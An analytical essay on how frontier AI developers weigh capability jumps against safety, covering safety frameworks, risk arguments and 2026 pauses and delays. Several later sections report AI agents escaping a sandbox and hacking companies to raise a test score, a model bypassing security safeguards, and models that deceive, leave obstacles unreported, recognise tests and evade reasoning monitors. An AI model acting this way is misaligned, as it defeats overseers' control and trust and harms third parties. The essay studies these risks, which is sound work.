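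The run itself probably cost little by Meta's standards. A common rule of thumb estimates training compute at six calculations per active parameter per token. Combined with Denain and Wu's assumptions about chips, it gives a cost of very roughly $60 million to $290 million. Fortune (2025) reported that Meta planned to spend about $72 billion on capital projects that year, so even the top of that range is about 0.4 percent of the planned spending. The lost time mattered more, and Meta went on to build a new team and rebuild its model from scratch.

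GPT-4.5 disappointed in a different way. Chen said it performed as OpenAI had projected, and that people preferred it to the older GPT-4o about 60 percent of the time for everyday use and almost 70 percent for professional work. But OpenAI charged developers 15 times as much for input as it did for GPT-4o, and 10 times as much for output. At the model's release, the company was unsure whether to keep offering it to developers, according to *OpenAI's GPT-4.5 Goes Big*. Careful preparation made the run likely to hit its technical target but couldn't ensure that customers would find the model worth the price.

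### Why steps usually make commercial sense

A developer that spent a year on one enormous run and released nothing in the meantime would lose sales. Anthropic's revenue grew 45 percent in the third quarter of 2026, to $16.8 billion, which was slow by its standards. Mowshowitz attributes the slow growth partly to users disliking several of Anthropic's recent models and being impressed by OpenAI's. If customers react that quickly to a weak release, a long gap between releases could be expensive.

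Training also uses chips that could serve customers. Tech Brew (2026) reported in April that OpenAI had dropped its Sora video model partly to free up compute, and that Anthropic was limiting use at busy times. A company short of chips gives up revenue for every extra chip it uses for training.

Each release also gives the developer information for the next one. Chen expected OpenAI to use GPT-4.5's broader knowledge in later reasoning models, so even a disappointing step can be useful. Bosworth described a healthy laboratory as one that builds a main model while some people work on an improved version and others explore new approaches. A developer that puts everything into one jump may have nothing else ready if the jump fails.

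These incentives favour smaller steps as long as the developer expects to keep selling in a competitive market. They are weaker for a company like Safe Superintelligence, which planned to sell nothing before reaching its goal, and for a developer that expects a jump to make ordinary revenue unimportant.

### Executives who fear spending too little

In September 2025, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said that "misspending a couple of hundred billion dollars" would be very unfortunate, but that "the risk is higher on the other side". He made the remark in a podcast interview, *Why Mark Zuckerberg is hyped on Meta's new glasses and superintelligence* (Zuckerberg and Heath, 2025), and it is quoted at length in *Mark Zuckerberg says Meta 'misspending a couple of hundred billion'* (Smith, 2025). He reasoned that superintelligence might be possible in three years, and that a company that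 had built its data centres expecting it to take five would then be badly placed to benefit.

The remark shows an unusual willingness to lose money. Meta had said it would invest at least $600 billion in the United States through 2028, so misspending $200 billion would lose a third of that. But Zuckerberg had evidently thought about the danger. In the same interview, according to Sources' *I saw Meta's new AI lab*, he called an AI bubble "quite possible" and recalled that many builders of railways and fibre-optic networks had taken on too much debt and gone out of business.

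Dario Amodei of Anthropic was more cautious. *OpenAI Highlights Massive Compute Advantage Over Anthropic to Investors* reports that in December 2025 he said some companies were "YOLO-ing" and had turned "the risk dial too far". According to Tech Brew, he thought it better to lose some customers for a while than to bankrupt the company by overestimating demand. The newsletter that reported the "YOLO" remark argued that demand had proved him wrong. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic's compute spending has since been growing about fourfold a year, compared with threefold at OpenAI.

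Both men were talking about money, and neither statement shows how large a chance of catastrophe the speaker would accept. A company with too many chips could use the extra ones to run more safety tests, and a company with too few could still skip tests it has the chips to run. Zuckerberg's fear of being late might also encourage him to rush safety work, but the interview is only weak evidence of that.

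### Why a model that works may not be safe

Developers have much better tests of whether a method works than of whether it is safe. They can measure ability by checking how well a model predicts text it has never seen. OpenAI's staff used the company's private code for this because they knew none of it was on the internet. A model can do well on such a test only by predicting well, and results from small models give a good idea of how a large one will score.

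Safety tests depend on how a model behaves, and a capable model may behave differently if it recognises that it is being tested. In *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, the Swedish mathematician Häggström (2025) calls the procedure largely circular, because developers can trust the results only if they already know that the model isn't deceiving them. Testing small models helps little, because a model too weak to hide what it is doing can't show whether a stronger version would hide it. Häggström adds that testers have to use the model before they know whether it is safe to use.

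Even an honest model could have rare faults that tests miss. If a developer runs 10,000 independent trials and sees no failures, it can be about 95 percent confident that the failure rate is below 3 in 10,000. If customers then gave the model 10 million similar tasks a day, it could still fail at up to 3,000 of them. Real use also includes situations that nobody thought to test.

Developers rely heavily on experience with earlier models. Much of Anthropic's confidence in Claude Opus 4.6 came from its similarity to models that people had used widely without signs of intentional misbehaviour, according to Axios' *Claude could be misused for "heinous crimes," Anthropic warns* (2026). Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026) also begins its argument about sabotage by the company's models with experience of prior models. Such experience is a poor guide to a model that is suddenly much more capable,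 though it is a reasonable guide when the new model is only slightly stronger.

The evidence may also get worse as models improve. According to a news report carried by Webull, Anthropic raised its rating of the risk from misaligned models in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low" and said that some of its tests no longer registered gains in ability. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, reports that the company warned investors in its prospectus that models were getting better at evading some safety techniques, and that its ability to measure their alignment "may decline as a result".

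A large training run is not necessarily dangerous. GPT-4.5 was OpenAI's largest model when it came out, but the company's tests found no significant increase in safety risk over its existing models (OpenAI, 2025). But a series of harmless runs could make a developer too confident about the next one, especially if none of the earlier models was capable enough to cause a catastrophe.

Restoring a checkpoint, an earlier saved copy of a model, would not undo harm the model had already done outside the company. Checkpoints help with technical failures, from which an engineer can recover with the loss of only some time and money.

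### How developers justify the risk they see

The leaders of these companies have publicly acknowledged the danger. Nolan reports that Amodei has put the chance that AI destroys humanity at between 10 and 25 percent, a figure that Häggström traces to a 2023 interview. That year, Sam Altman of OpenAI described the worst case as "lights out for all of us". Both men and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind signed a public statement on the risk of extinction from AI. According to Semafor's *How do you price the end of the world?* (2026), an Anthropic researcher resigned in September 2026, warning that frontier laboratories were "gambling with our lives", and a colleague put the chance of extinction above 10 percent.

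These are personal judgments about AI as a whole, including other companies' systems and future models. A developer could hold such a view and still honestly rate its next model as low-risk. If 30 future models each carried an independent 0.5 percent chance of catastrophe, the total risk would be about 14 percent. The risk might instead come almost entirely from one later model, perhaps one produced by a jump in capability.

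Häggström suggests several reasons why developers continue, while admitting it is hard to know other people's motives. They may think someone else will build the technology anyway, or that it is safer in their own hands. DeepMind's founders wanted to create superintelligence for everyone's benefit. OpenAI's founders distrusted DeepMind, and the founders of Anthropic and xAI later distrusted OpenAI. Developers may also be overconfident about solving the safety problem in time, or may be responding to commercial pressure. Limited liability, which caps what shareholders can lose, makes that pressure harder to resist.

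Anthropic's prospectus fits several of these explanations. As Mowshowitz reads it, the company will let outside evaluators work inside it, but will adopt its other proposals for slowing down only if the whole industry does. The company also tells investors that it will lose to its rivals if it can't get AI systems to do its research. A company can reach that position after long deliberation, but deliberating doesn't reduce the risk. Developers do sometimes stop, as OpenAI did in 2026.

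The Manhattan Project physicists who worried about igniting the atmosphere faced a comparable decision. Three of them studied the question and found ignition very unlikely, but their report ended by calling further work "highly desirable". Häggström concludes that the project carried out the first nuclear test, in July 1945, while some doubt remained. The report he cites is dated 1946, so its wording doesn't prove what the physicists thought on the day of the test. The call for further work fits poorly with Arthur Compton's later account of a limit on the risk of about three in a million, because people who wanted better experimental evidence would have struggled to calculate the risk so exactly.

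Even so, the physicists could analyse a specific reaction and estimate whether it would sustain itself. AI developers have no comparable theory of how a much more capable system would behave. Amodei's lower figure of 10 percent is more than 30,000 times Compton's limit, although it covers a whole technology rather than a single test.

### How careful decisions can add up to a reckless one

The developer most optimistic about a route is the most likely to try it, and so is the developer most confident that it is safe. Suppose five developers each carefully study a jump that is too dangerous to attempt, and each has an independent 10 percent chance of wrongly judging it acceptable. The chance that all five refuse is 59 percent, which leaves a 41 percent chance that at least one goes ahead. If the jump carries a 30 percent chance of catastrophe, the overall risk is at least 12 percent, even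 though each developer decided carefully.

Philosophers call this the unilateralist's curse. It can arise whenever several people can each take an action that affects everyone, even if none of them is greedy or careless. If the same five developers considered four such jumps, one after another, there would be an 88 percent chance that at least one of them attempted a jump.

Requiring several developers to agree would reduce the danger, but it could also block a jump worth making. The table assumes that each developer also has a 10 percent chance of wrongly rejecting an acceptable jump.

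| Developers who must agree | Chance that a jump that is too dangerous goes ahead | Chance that an acceptable jump is blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Any one | 41% | 0.001% |
| Any two | 8% | 0.05% |
| Any three | 0.9% | 0.9% |
| All five | 0.001% | 41% |

On these numbers, a simple majority works well. Real developers' mistakes would not be fully independent, because they use similar tests and read the same research. If all five always made the same mistakes, a jump that was too dangerous would have a 10 percent chance of going ahead in every row, and consulting rivals would achieve nothing. An outside reviewer would help only if it used different evidence or methods.

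### Bostrom's case for accepting a large risk

A deliberate gamble might still be justified if the alternative were bad enough. Nick Bostrom compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition. About 170,000 people die every day, and he argues that superintelligence might prevent most of those deaths by curing disease and reversing ageing.

Bostrom's simplest calculation assumes that people now alive have 40 years left on average without superintelligence, and would have 1,400 with it if all went well. If p is the chance that it kills everyone, building it at once lengthens the average life when

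(1 − p) × 1,400 > 40,

which is true for any p below about 97 percent. If superintelligence added only 20 years, making 60 in total, the limit would be 33 percent.

That calculation compares building superintelligence now with never building it. Bostrom also works out how long people should wait if safety research gradually lowers the risk.

| Yearly fall in the risk | Initial risk of 5% | Initial risk of 20% | Initial risk of 50% |
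|---|---|---|---|
| None | Launch at once | Launch at once | Launch at once |
| 1% | Launch at once | Launch at once | Launch at once |
| 10% | Launch at once | Wait 8 months | Wait 9.4 years |
| 50% | Wait 7 months | Wait 2.6 years | Wait 3.9 years |

The yearly falls in risk are proportional, so a 10 percent fall takes a 20 percent risk down to 18 percent. The 8-month result comes from weighing deaths during the delay against the risk of catastrophe at launch. The model assumes that people have 40 years left on average, so 2.5 percent die each year. At a risk of 20 percent, four-fifths of them would have survived a launch, so about 2 percent of people lose their chance of a much longer life during a year's delay. That delay also lowers the risk of catastrophe by about 2 percentage points, so waiting is barely worthwhile, and it soon stops being worthwhile as the risk falls.

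The results are sensitive to the assumptions. If people value each future year 3 percent less than the one before, the 8-month wait becomes 2.6 years, and with a 50 percent risk that never falls, the best choice is never to launch. This version of the model also spreads deaths evenly over time. About 170,000 people die each day, or about 0.8 percent of the world's population a year. That is less than a third of the model's rate, so the model probably overstates the harm of a short delay. Bostrom deliberately leaves out future generations, who would never exist if everyone died.

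The 97 percent limit is a poor guide to whether a developer should attempt a jump, because the developer can usually reach the same capability later by taking steps. In the earlier example, a single jump carried a 33 percent chance of catastrophe, while four steps with testing carried a 27 percent chance but took nine months longer. At Bostrom's death rate, nearly 2 percent of people would die of ordinary causes during those months. Someone alive today would have a 72 percent chance of benefiting if the developer took steps and a 67 percent chance if it jumped, so the jump is the worse choice in this example even for people now alive. The jump would be better if testing taught the developer nothing.

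### Häggström's case against imposing it

Häggström also compares AI developers to a taxi driver who offers to jump the car across a bridge that has begun to open. The jump would save five minutes, with a 1 percent chance of killing everyone in the car. Any sensible passenger would refuse, but the driver at least asks. AI developers, in Häggström's view, are risking the lives of 8 billion people while asking few or none of them.

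A developer would be choosing for everyone, unlike Bostrom's patient, who chooses surgery for herself. People could reasonably disagree about the choice, because someone with a fatal illness has much more to gain from a fast launch than a healthy 20-year-old who could wait ten years for a safer one.

Häggström accepts that medicine's rule of informed consent can't simply apply to the whole world, because nobody could carry out a large project if every person had a veto. He asks instead for democratic consent from well-informed voters in elections where AI risk is a central issue. He also wants developers to show that the risk is small before they deploy a system.

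How small the risk must be is a matter of judgment. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson has said he would not halt AI development over an extinction risk below 2 percent, because AI might save humanity from other dangers. Häggström doesn't give an exact limit, but his is far below the present risk, which he thinks is well above 10 percent. He also warns against applying such a limit to each new model separately. If every release carried an independent 2 percent chance of extinction, 35 releases would be more likely than not to cause it.

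One reply is that people who might have lived much longer will die during a delay, and they haven't consented to that either. This is a serious objection to a permanent ban, but a weaker justification for a jump by a single company, which would bring the benefits months or a few years sooner and leave the public less time to see weaker systems and decide whether to go further.

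## What have developers done when speed and safety conflicted?

Developers lose money and time when they hold back a finished model or delay a training run. These decisions are therefore better evidence of how much a developer will give up for safety than a chief executive's warning that AI is dangerous, which requires little sacrifice. Developers made several such decisions in 2026. Some had also decided in advance what they would do if a rival went ahead without comparable precautions.

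### Promises that depend on rivals

Leading developers publish safety frameworks, voluntary policies that describe what protections a model needs as it becomes more dangerous. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has two danger levels. A model with "High" capability in a tracked area, such as AI self-improvement, needs adequate safeguards before deployment, and one with "Critical" capability also needs them during development.

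The framework also allows OpenAI to lower the safeguards it requires of itself if another developer builds or releases a High or Critical system in the same area without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first rigorously confirm that this has happened. It must also judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, announce the change, and stay more protective than the other developer.

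OpenAI doesn't say how large an increase in risk would count as meaningful. Suppose a rival's system carries a 10 percent chance of severe harm, and OpenAI's system would add 1 percentage point with full safeguards or 3 points with weaker ones. OpenAI could call the extra 2 points small compared with the rival's 10 percent, even though weakening its safeguards would triple the risk it adds. The requirement to stay more protective than the rival doesn't help much if the rival is very careless. Similarly, in Polborn's model, stricter developers relax their rules to match those of the loosest developer.

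Anthropic's first policy, in 2023, had no such exception. The company committed to pause development if it could not put adequate protections in place before reaching the next level of capability, according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. It dropped that commitment on 24 February 2026. One executive said unilateral commitments didn't make sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", as quoted in Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*.

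Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) also gives a safety argument for the change: if a careful developer paused while others carried on with weak protections, the least careful developers would set the pace, and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. Version 3.4, which took effect in July, replaces the old commitment with three that depend on competitors.

| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
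|---|---|
| Anthropic has a highly capable model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one | To delay as needed until it can argue strongly that it has contained catastrophic risk, or until it loses its lead |
| Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or close to one, can argue strongly that it has contained the risk | To match or exceed their protections, delaying if necessary |
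| A competitor has a much better protection that Anthropic could adopt at similar cost | To make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily to delay |

Anthropic does not promise to delay when a careless rival is ahead of it or close behind, which is when the pressure to race is greatest. In other cases, it says only that it would strongly consider pausing.

The second promise resembles the conditional pacing in Fudenberg and Koh's model, where each company holds back as long as the other does. But a single careless competitor would release Anthropic from the promise. If each of four competitors had an independent 80 percent chance of meeting the standard, the chance that all four would meet it would be only 41 percent.

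The first promise may not apply often either. In November, Anthropic said it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated research, which it uses to define a highly capable model. But Amodei says American frontier developers are rarely more than a few months apart, so the company could reasonably say it had no clear evidence of a large lead. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz objects that Anthropic can now release an unsafe model to keep up with rivals and could rewrite even its promise about leading.

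Keeping the promise could be expensive. *Anthropic's pause is the most expensive alarm* describes an imagined case in which Anthropic has a two-month lead when its researchers find that the usual arguments for its model's safety have failed. Delaying costs the company perhaps $2 billion of its market value a day, or about $120 billion if the delay uses up the whole lead. That puts the company under great pressure to try the cheapest repairs first.

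Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* sets out protocols that the company describes as its current understanding of how to handle severe risks. It has revised them three times since May 2024, most recently in April 2026. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a review of the latest update, considers it an improvement but finds that the company still relies on its own judgement, with little accountability to outsiders. This leaves the company free to decide case by case how to respond to rivals. By February, its chief executive had suggested that no single company could slow development without help from regulators, according to Semafor.

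### Claude Mythos Preview

On 7 April 2026, Anthropic revealed that an unreleased model, Claude Mythos Preview, could find and exploit security flaws that had gone unnoticed in widely used software for nearly two decades. It gave the model only to selected organisations, so that they could secure their software. In June, Epoch AI assessed the public evidence in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) and found a real jump in the ability to exploit flaws, about seven months ahead of the earlier trend. The practical gain in finding flaws was less clear.

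Anthropic's Mythos model taught itself to hack, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*, which suggests that the skills came from general training. Some improvement was foreseeable, because a model that understands code better is likely to be better at breaking it, but a forecast based on the trend would have put this level of skill several months later. Anthropic therefore seems to have made a jump in one area without planning it. The company could decide who would use the model, but the capability already existed by then.

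Restricting a model can be costly because its most profitable period is short. Dean Ball, an AI policy writer quoted by Willison (2026), argued in June that developers recover much of a model's training cost in the first few months after release, before competitors catch up and profit margins fall. If that period lasted four months, each week of delay would use up about 6 percent of it. On 9 June, nine weeks after revealing Mythos, Anthropic publicly released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class with added safeguards that sent some requests to a weaker model.

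By this estimate, Anthropic might have lost about half of the most profitable period. The estimate is probably too high, because some organisations were using Mythos during those weeks, and a delay shortens the profitable period only if rivals still catch up at the same time. The episode also hurt the whole industry politically, because it led the Trump administration to take a role in deciding which models companies could release. Ball was objecting to government limits on releases, but his argument applies just as well to a developer that holds a model back voluntarily.

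### The Hugging Face break-in and OpenAI's pauses

On 21 July, OpenAI revealed that its agents had escaped a locked test environment and reached the open internet. They had then broken into at least two companies, Hugging Face and Modal Labs, to try to score higher on a cybersecurity test. Altman said it was the first security breach he had felt "viscerally" and that it had forced OpenAI to pause its model training, Axios reported.

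On 18 August, OpenAI announced a two-week pause in some of its reinforcement learning, a form of post-training that rewards a model for good results. The next day Siegler (2026), in *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?*, compared the mood to a motor race under a caution flag, when drivers must slow down and may not overtake. But no formal agreement stopped any AI company from getting ahead of its rivals. Siegler cited only possible future arrangements, such as a White House plan to vet frontier models before wide release and Demis Hassabis's proposal for an industry standards body.

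A second pause followed in September, after an internal model got around OpenAI's security safeguards and gained unauthorised internet access, according to Lotz (2026) in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*. OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October. The company reported in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) that it then cut live internet access from frontier training and set up a central system that can stop a job's model output within 35 seconds of an order to halt.

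The September pause was broader than the one in August, but it lasted only 11 days. If OpenAI's closest rivals were four months behind, they could have closed about a tenth of the gap in that time. The pause also had a commercial benefit, since another break-in could have brought more lawsuits and stricter regulation. OpenAI stopped because of a failure it had already seen, so the pause does not show whether it would stop for a danger it only expected.

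Anthropic did not at first stop its own training after the July break-in. In September, Amodei wrote that every frontier company should act as if the incident had happened to it, and acknowledged that Anthropic had experienced similar but less severe incidents. Anthropic committed to letting outside evaluators work inside the company.

### One model shelved and another released

OpenAI had planned to release a model called GPT-6.1 Astra in October. Reuters reported on 28 September that the company had shelved it because, according to safety chief Saachi Jain, it fell short of company standards in alignment tests. *The Wall Street Journal* had reported that the model was more deceptive and had trouble keeping to the tasks it had permission to do.

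This decision was a bigger sacrifice than a short pause would have been. OpenAI had already paid for the training, and it gave up the sales the model would have brought. It also told customers and investors that a new product had failed its safety tests, which companies prefer to avoid. But the work was not necessarily wasted, since researchers can reuse data and methods from an unreleased model.

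In November, OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra, a successor to GPT-6 Astra. *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026) reports that the new model scored about the same as its predecessor on most alignment tests and took fewer improper actions in simulated workplace tasks. But in two tests it more often failed to mention obstacles that had blocked its work. OpenAI also reported in the system card, its safety report on the model, that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognising tests and that in some of them it was better at evading monitors that read its reasoning.

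OpenAI therefore enforced a standard against a model that was nearly ready to sell. The results for GPT-6.2 Astra suggest that the standard was roughly that a new model should be no worse than the previous one. This standard could stop a clearly less trustworthy model, but if models are becoming more capable and harder to test, a model with the same scores as its predecessor could still be more dangerous.

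### Can one developer slow down alone?

A week after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in, employees of several AI companies published an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier", urging the US government to back an international framework that could slow AI development. More than 1,200 people at leading AI companies signed it, including staff at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. They wrote that no laboratory could slow down alone because of "intense competitive pressure". Altman said that OpenAI had helped shape the wording. Leo Gao, a signatory from OpenAI, compared the coming intelligence explosion to a runaway nuclear chain reaction.

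In June, Anthropic became the first frontier developer to call for a globally coordinated pause mechanism. Claude was then writing more than 80 percent of the company's code. But Axios also reported that roughly 40 percent of the US stock market was tied to expectations about AI, so a lot of money depended on continued growth.

OpenAI stopped its most important training for 11 days in September and released a leading model in November, so the claim that nobody can slow down alone is too strong if it includes short delays. A developer a few months ahead can lose a few weeks and stay ahead, and one that is level with its rivals can probably recover from a short delay. The claim is more plausible for a delay of six months or a year, which could put a developer well behind and make it harder to raise money for its next training run.

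The claim can also become true because developers believe it, since each one that does keeps racing and the others can see this. A petition for a common rule may help bring one about, but rivals in a coordination game need good evidence that someone has slowed down, and a petition doesn't provide it.

### Amodei's September essay and its critics

In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (12 September), Amodei (2026) gave two reasons for slowing down. The first was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since roughly the summer, mainly because AI systems were helping to build the next generation. The second was that the Hugging Face break-in had shown how a large group of agents could pursue a goal nobody had given them. Amodei worried that within 6 to 12 months a similar group might be able to use a botnet (a network of hijacked computers) to take over the internet and cause hundreds of billions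 of dollars in damage.

His plan had three steps. First, frontier companies would give outside evaluators employee-like access to check whether the companies were keeping their safety commitments. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on common safety standards and limits on the rate of unchecked progress, with government help where competition law might prevent such agreements. Finally, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. Pacing did not mean halting training or technical progress.

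Amodei thought the 2023 calls for a pause made little sense, because the models of the time could not deceive people or carry out cyberattacks well enough for researchers to learn about those dangers from them. He compared studying them to learning about human psychology from experiments on bacteria. He now believes an extra year or two before models reach critical levels would greatly reduce the risk, if developers used it for alignment research. In terms of Gan's formula, he thinks safety knowledge would now grow quickly enough to make waiting worthwhile.

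But Amodei also wrote that companies in democracies could slow down only by as much as their lead over China. If that lead is about four months, as Epoch AI's comparison of models suggests, they could not gain a year or two unless China slowed down too or their lead grew. Amodei wants to protect the American lead by restricting exports of advanced chips.

*AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the leaders of three rival companies supported the essay on the day it appeared. Elon Musk, who had not joined earlier calls for a slowdown, wrote that "Dario is right". Altman agreed that the industry needed to pace frontier development, and Hassabis said the direction was correct but the details needed work. None of them committed to a particular speed.

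David Sacks, President Trump's former AI adviser, argued that slowing down would let foreign adversaries catch up. He dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government. If they didn't, he wrote, people would know that the essay was "just another bid for regulatory capture", meaning an attempt to shape regulation for the companies' benefit. Two days after the essay appeared, Trump called fears that AI would destroy humanity a "hoax", the Associated Press reported.

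Ben Thompson, who writes about technology and business strategy, rejected the case for slowing down on other grounds. In *Frontier Overhangs* (2026), he objects to giving people who may exist in future the same moral weight as people alive now, because he thinks this makes almost any innovation look too dangerous. He also doubts that anyone can foresee the future well enough to justify such caution, and trusts people to solve problems as they arise. His objection about future people is weaker against Amodei's essay than against some others, because a botnet that disabled the internet next year would harm people alive today.

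### Anthropic's delay and the speed limit

Anthropic partly met Sacks's challenge on 30 November, when Amodei announced that it had delayed pre-training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. The company would wait longer if it was not satisfied with its progress on safety and security. No incident had prompted the decision. Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* that the company had also paused the general release of new frontier models until it improved the classifiers that detect misuse.

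The company used the time to do more safety work. Constantin reports that dozens of its engineers and researchers had already switched from capabilities to alignment, security and safeguards, and that more than 100 others were following, including some of the most senior capabilities leaders. Amodei said that Anthropic had found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. That count is a poor measure of how much safer the company became, because one serious flaw can matter more than thousands of minor ones.

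The accompanying essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), proposed a federal law based on five principles: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, and pacing more generally. The speed limit would require a developer to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Anthropic adopted a 14-day wait for itself, as an experiment that it might extend. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026) attributes the shorter period to pressure from investors and the need to keep up with rivals.

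The table shows how such a limit would work if each new model helped build its successor and work on the successor began only after the wait.

| Time needed to build the next model | Models a year with no wait | With a 14-day wait | With a 60-day wait | With a 90-day wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 180 days | 2.0 | 1.9 | 1.5 | 1.4 |
| 60 days | 6.1 | 4.9 | 3.0 | 2.4 |
| 7 days | 52 | 17 | 5.4 | 3.8 |

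A 14-day wait makes little difference while a new generation takes months. If AI systems could build their successors in a week, the wait would matter a great deal and give people time to notice that something was wrong. The effect would be smaller than the table suggests, because a developer could keep using older models for research during the wait. A waiting period also doesn't limit the size of each step, so a developer could still attempt a capability jump with a single enormous training run.

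When Anthropic slowed down, it was progressing about twice as fast as it had earlier, by METR's estimate. At that pace, a company that stopped all work for six weeks would still make about 1.8 years' worth of earlier progress over the year. Anthropic delayed only one stage of work on one generation, so it probably lost less progress than it would have by stopping all work for six weeks. Amodei was right when he wrote in September that progress would "still seem fast".

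Amodei called the six-week delay "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If the nearest rival were three months behind, six weeks would be about half of Anthropic's lead. Investors did not seem alarmed. Anthropic had gone public earlier that month at $83 a share. On the day of the announcement, its shares rose about 8 percent in early trading, to $98.85. One morning's trading is weak evidence, because other news also affects share prices, but it does not support the idea that investors will always punish a company for a delay this long.

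Other developers gave a mixed response. On the same day, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed evolving limits on how far AI could surpass human intelligence, along with shared safety standards. According to The Information's *OpenAI's 'Pacing 2.0' Problem*, Altman had also taken staff through three pacing proposals under discussion in the industry, but OpenAI would probably struggle to get every frontier developer to agree. A day before Anthropic's announcement, Google DeepMind had credited self-improvement, which Amodei wanted to slow down, for a leap in the abilities of its Gemini models.

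### Do calls for restraint protect the leaders?

Some critics accept that Amodei is sincere but think that slowing down would also suit his company. Thompson argues that models have improved so quickly that several gaps, which he calls overhangs, have opened and are causing problems for the leading developers. Slower progress would narrow them. He once expected Anthropic and OpenAI to earn large profits by combining their models with their own agent software. But Microsoft now uses software that works with models from several companies, which makes it easier to switch from one developer's model to another's. Albergotti made a similar point in the title of a September column, *Pacing the frontier is more about business models than AI models* (2026).

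Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, believes Amodei's concern about safety is genuine but comes second to his commercial ambitions, since he was "not worried enough to delay going public". In Karpf's view, all of Amodei's proposals benefit Anthropic, and the company can revise them if they get in its way. A law that required every developer to test and audit its models as Anthropic does would cost Anthropic less than it would cost its rivals.

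Karpf also doubts that embedded evaluators would stay independent. Bank supervisors have power because the government requires banks to admit them, whereas Anthropic invited its evaluators and can ask them to leave. An evaluator who earned a fifth of what Anthropic's employees earn might soon apply for a job there. METR worked unpaid, which answers part of this criticism, but Anthropic still controlled which confidential details METR could publish.

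Amodei replied to an earlier version of the charge in August. He said Anthropic tries to make proposals that slow down frontier companies and help smaller competitors (quoted in Fortune's *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a DMV for AI*, 2026). He had earlier given the example of California's SB 53, which exempts companies with annual revenue below $500 million. Anthropic supported the exemption to protect start-ups.

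That is a good answer to the claim that Anthropic wants to crush small companies with paperwork. It is a less convincing answer to Thompson, because the leading developers could still benefit from a slower race among themselves. If three companies each spend an extra 10 billion dollars to keep up with the other two and none of them gains customers, a common limit would save each of them that money and also reduce the danger. Since a common limit can serve both safety and profit, a developer's support for one is weak evidence of which it cares about more.

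A company could also cite safety to explain a delay caused by technical problems or a shortage of chips. No public account shows that OpenAI or Anthropic did this. It would be strange to hide an ordinary delay by disclosing that a model had failed its alignment tests, as OpenAI did, or by moving some of the company's most senior capabilities leads to safety work, as Anthropic did.

Sacks's challenge tests motives better than the content of the proposals does, because a developer that wanted only protection from competition would have no reason to slow down before the law made its rivals slow down too.

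### What the decisions cost

| Decision | What the developer gave up | What happened to the next advance |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic restricts Mythos Preview | About nine weeks of general sales | It already existed, and the public got a similar model in June |
| OpenAI pauses training in August and September | Two weeks of some training, then 11 days of its most advanced work | OpenAI resumed work on it |
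| OpenAI shelves GPT-6.1 Astra | A nearly finished product and some weeks of sales | GPT-6.2 Astra followed in November |
| Anthropic delays pre-training | At least six weeks, and the work of many senior staff | Anthropic plans to begin in January |
| Anthropic adopts a 14-day wait | Two weeks of a new model's help with research | It arrives slightly later |

OpenAI's shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra and Anthropic's delay to its training are the most revealing cases. OpenAI gave up sales of a product it had already paid to develop. Anthropic acted before anything had gone wrong, without a promise that its rivals would follow, and reassigned people whose work on capabilities would be hard to replace quickly. Both companies were willing to lose several weeks for safety during a close race, but neither decision shows that they would accept a loss large enough to drop them from the leading group.

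Other decisions suggest that developers might not slow down for safety. In February, Anthropic abandoned its promise to pause, when keeping it might have meant falling behind. The wait it adopted in November was about a sixth to a quarter as long as the one Amodei recommended for everyone. The difference is a rough measure of how much longer Anthropic would wait under a common rule than alone, although Amodei may also have proposed a longer period because he expected Congress to shorten it.

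OpenAI's decision not to go public in 2026 is harder to interpret. Altman said OpenAI had too much safety work to do and would do it better as a private company. Staying private could mean giving up a large amount of new money, but it also spared OpenAI the scrutiny of a public listing a few weeks after the worst security failure in its history.

Amodei maintains that Anthropic has many times given up revenue or a substantial part of its commercial lead to follow its mission. In an early example that supports him, Anthropic held back the first version of Claude for about six months because it was unsure the model was safe, he recalled in the Council on Foreign Relations' *CEO Speaker Series*. OpenAI released ChatGPT first and became the best-known company in the industry. The delay may have set Anthropic back more than any of its decisions in 2026, though it could not have known that at the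 time. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, considers the company's wider record mixed. He writes that it sometimes makes sacrifices to do the right thing and sometimes doesn't, and that in some cases it may have had little choice.

Mowshowitz also criticises the strategy behind that record. Amodei calls the strategy a "race to the top" and wants Anthropic to lead so that other companies will copy its safety practices, but he admits that being ahead also speeds up the whole field. If Anthropic's practices are still far from adequate, as Mowshowitz believes, rivals that copy both its speed and its precautions could leave the world less safe. Amodei thinks stopping AI development is neither feasible nor desirable, but says Anthropic would stop if it concluded that safe AI was impossible.
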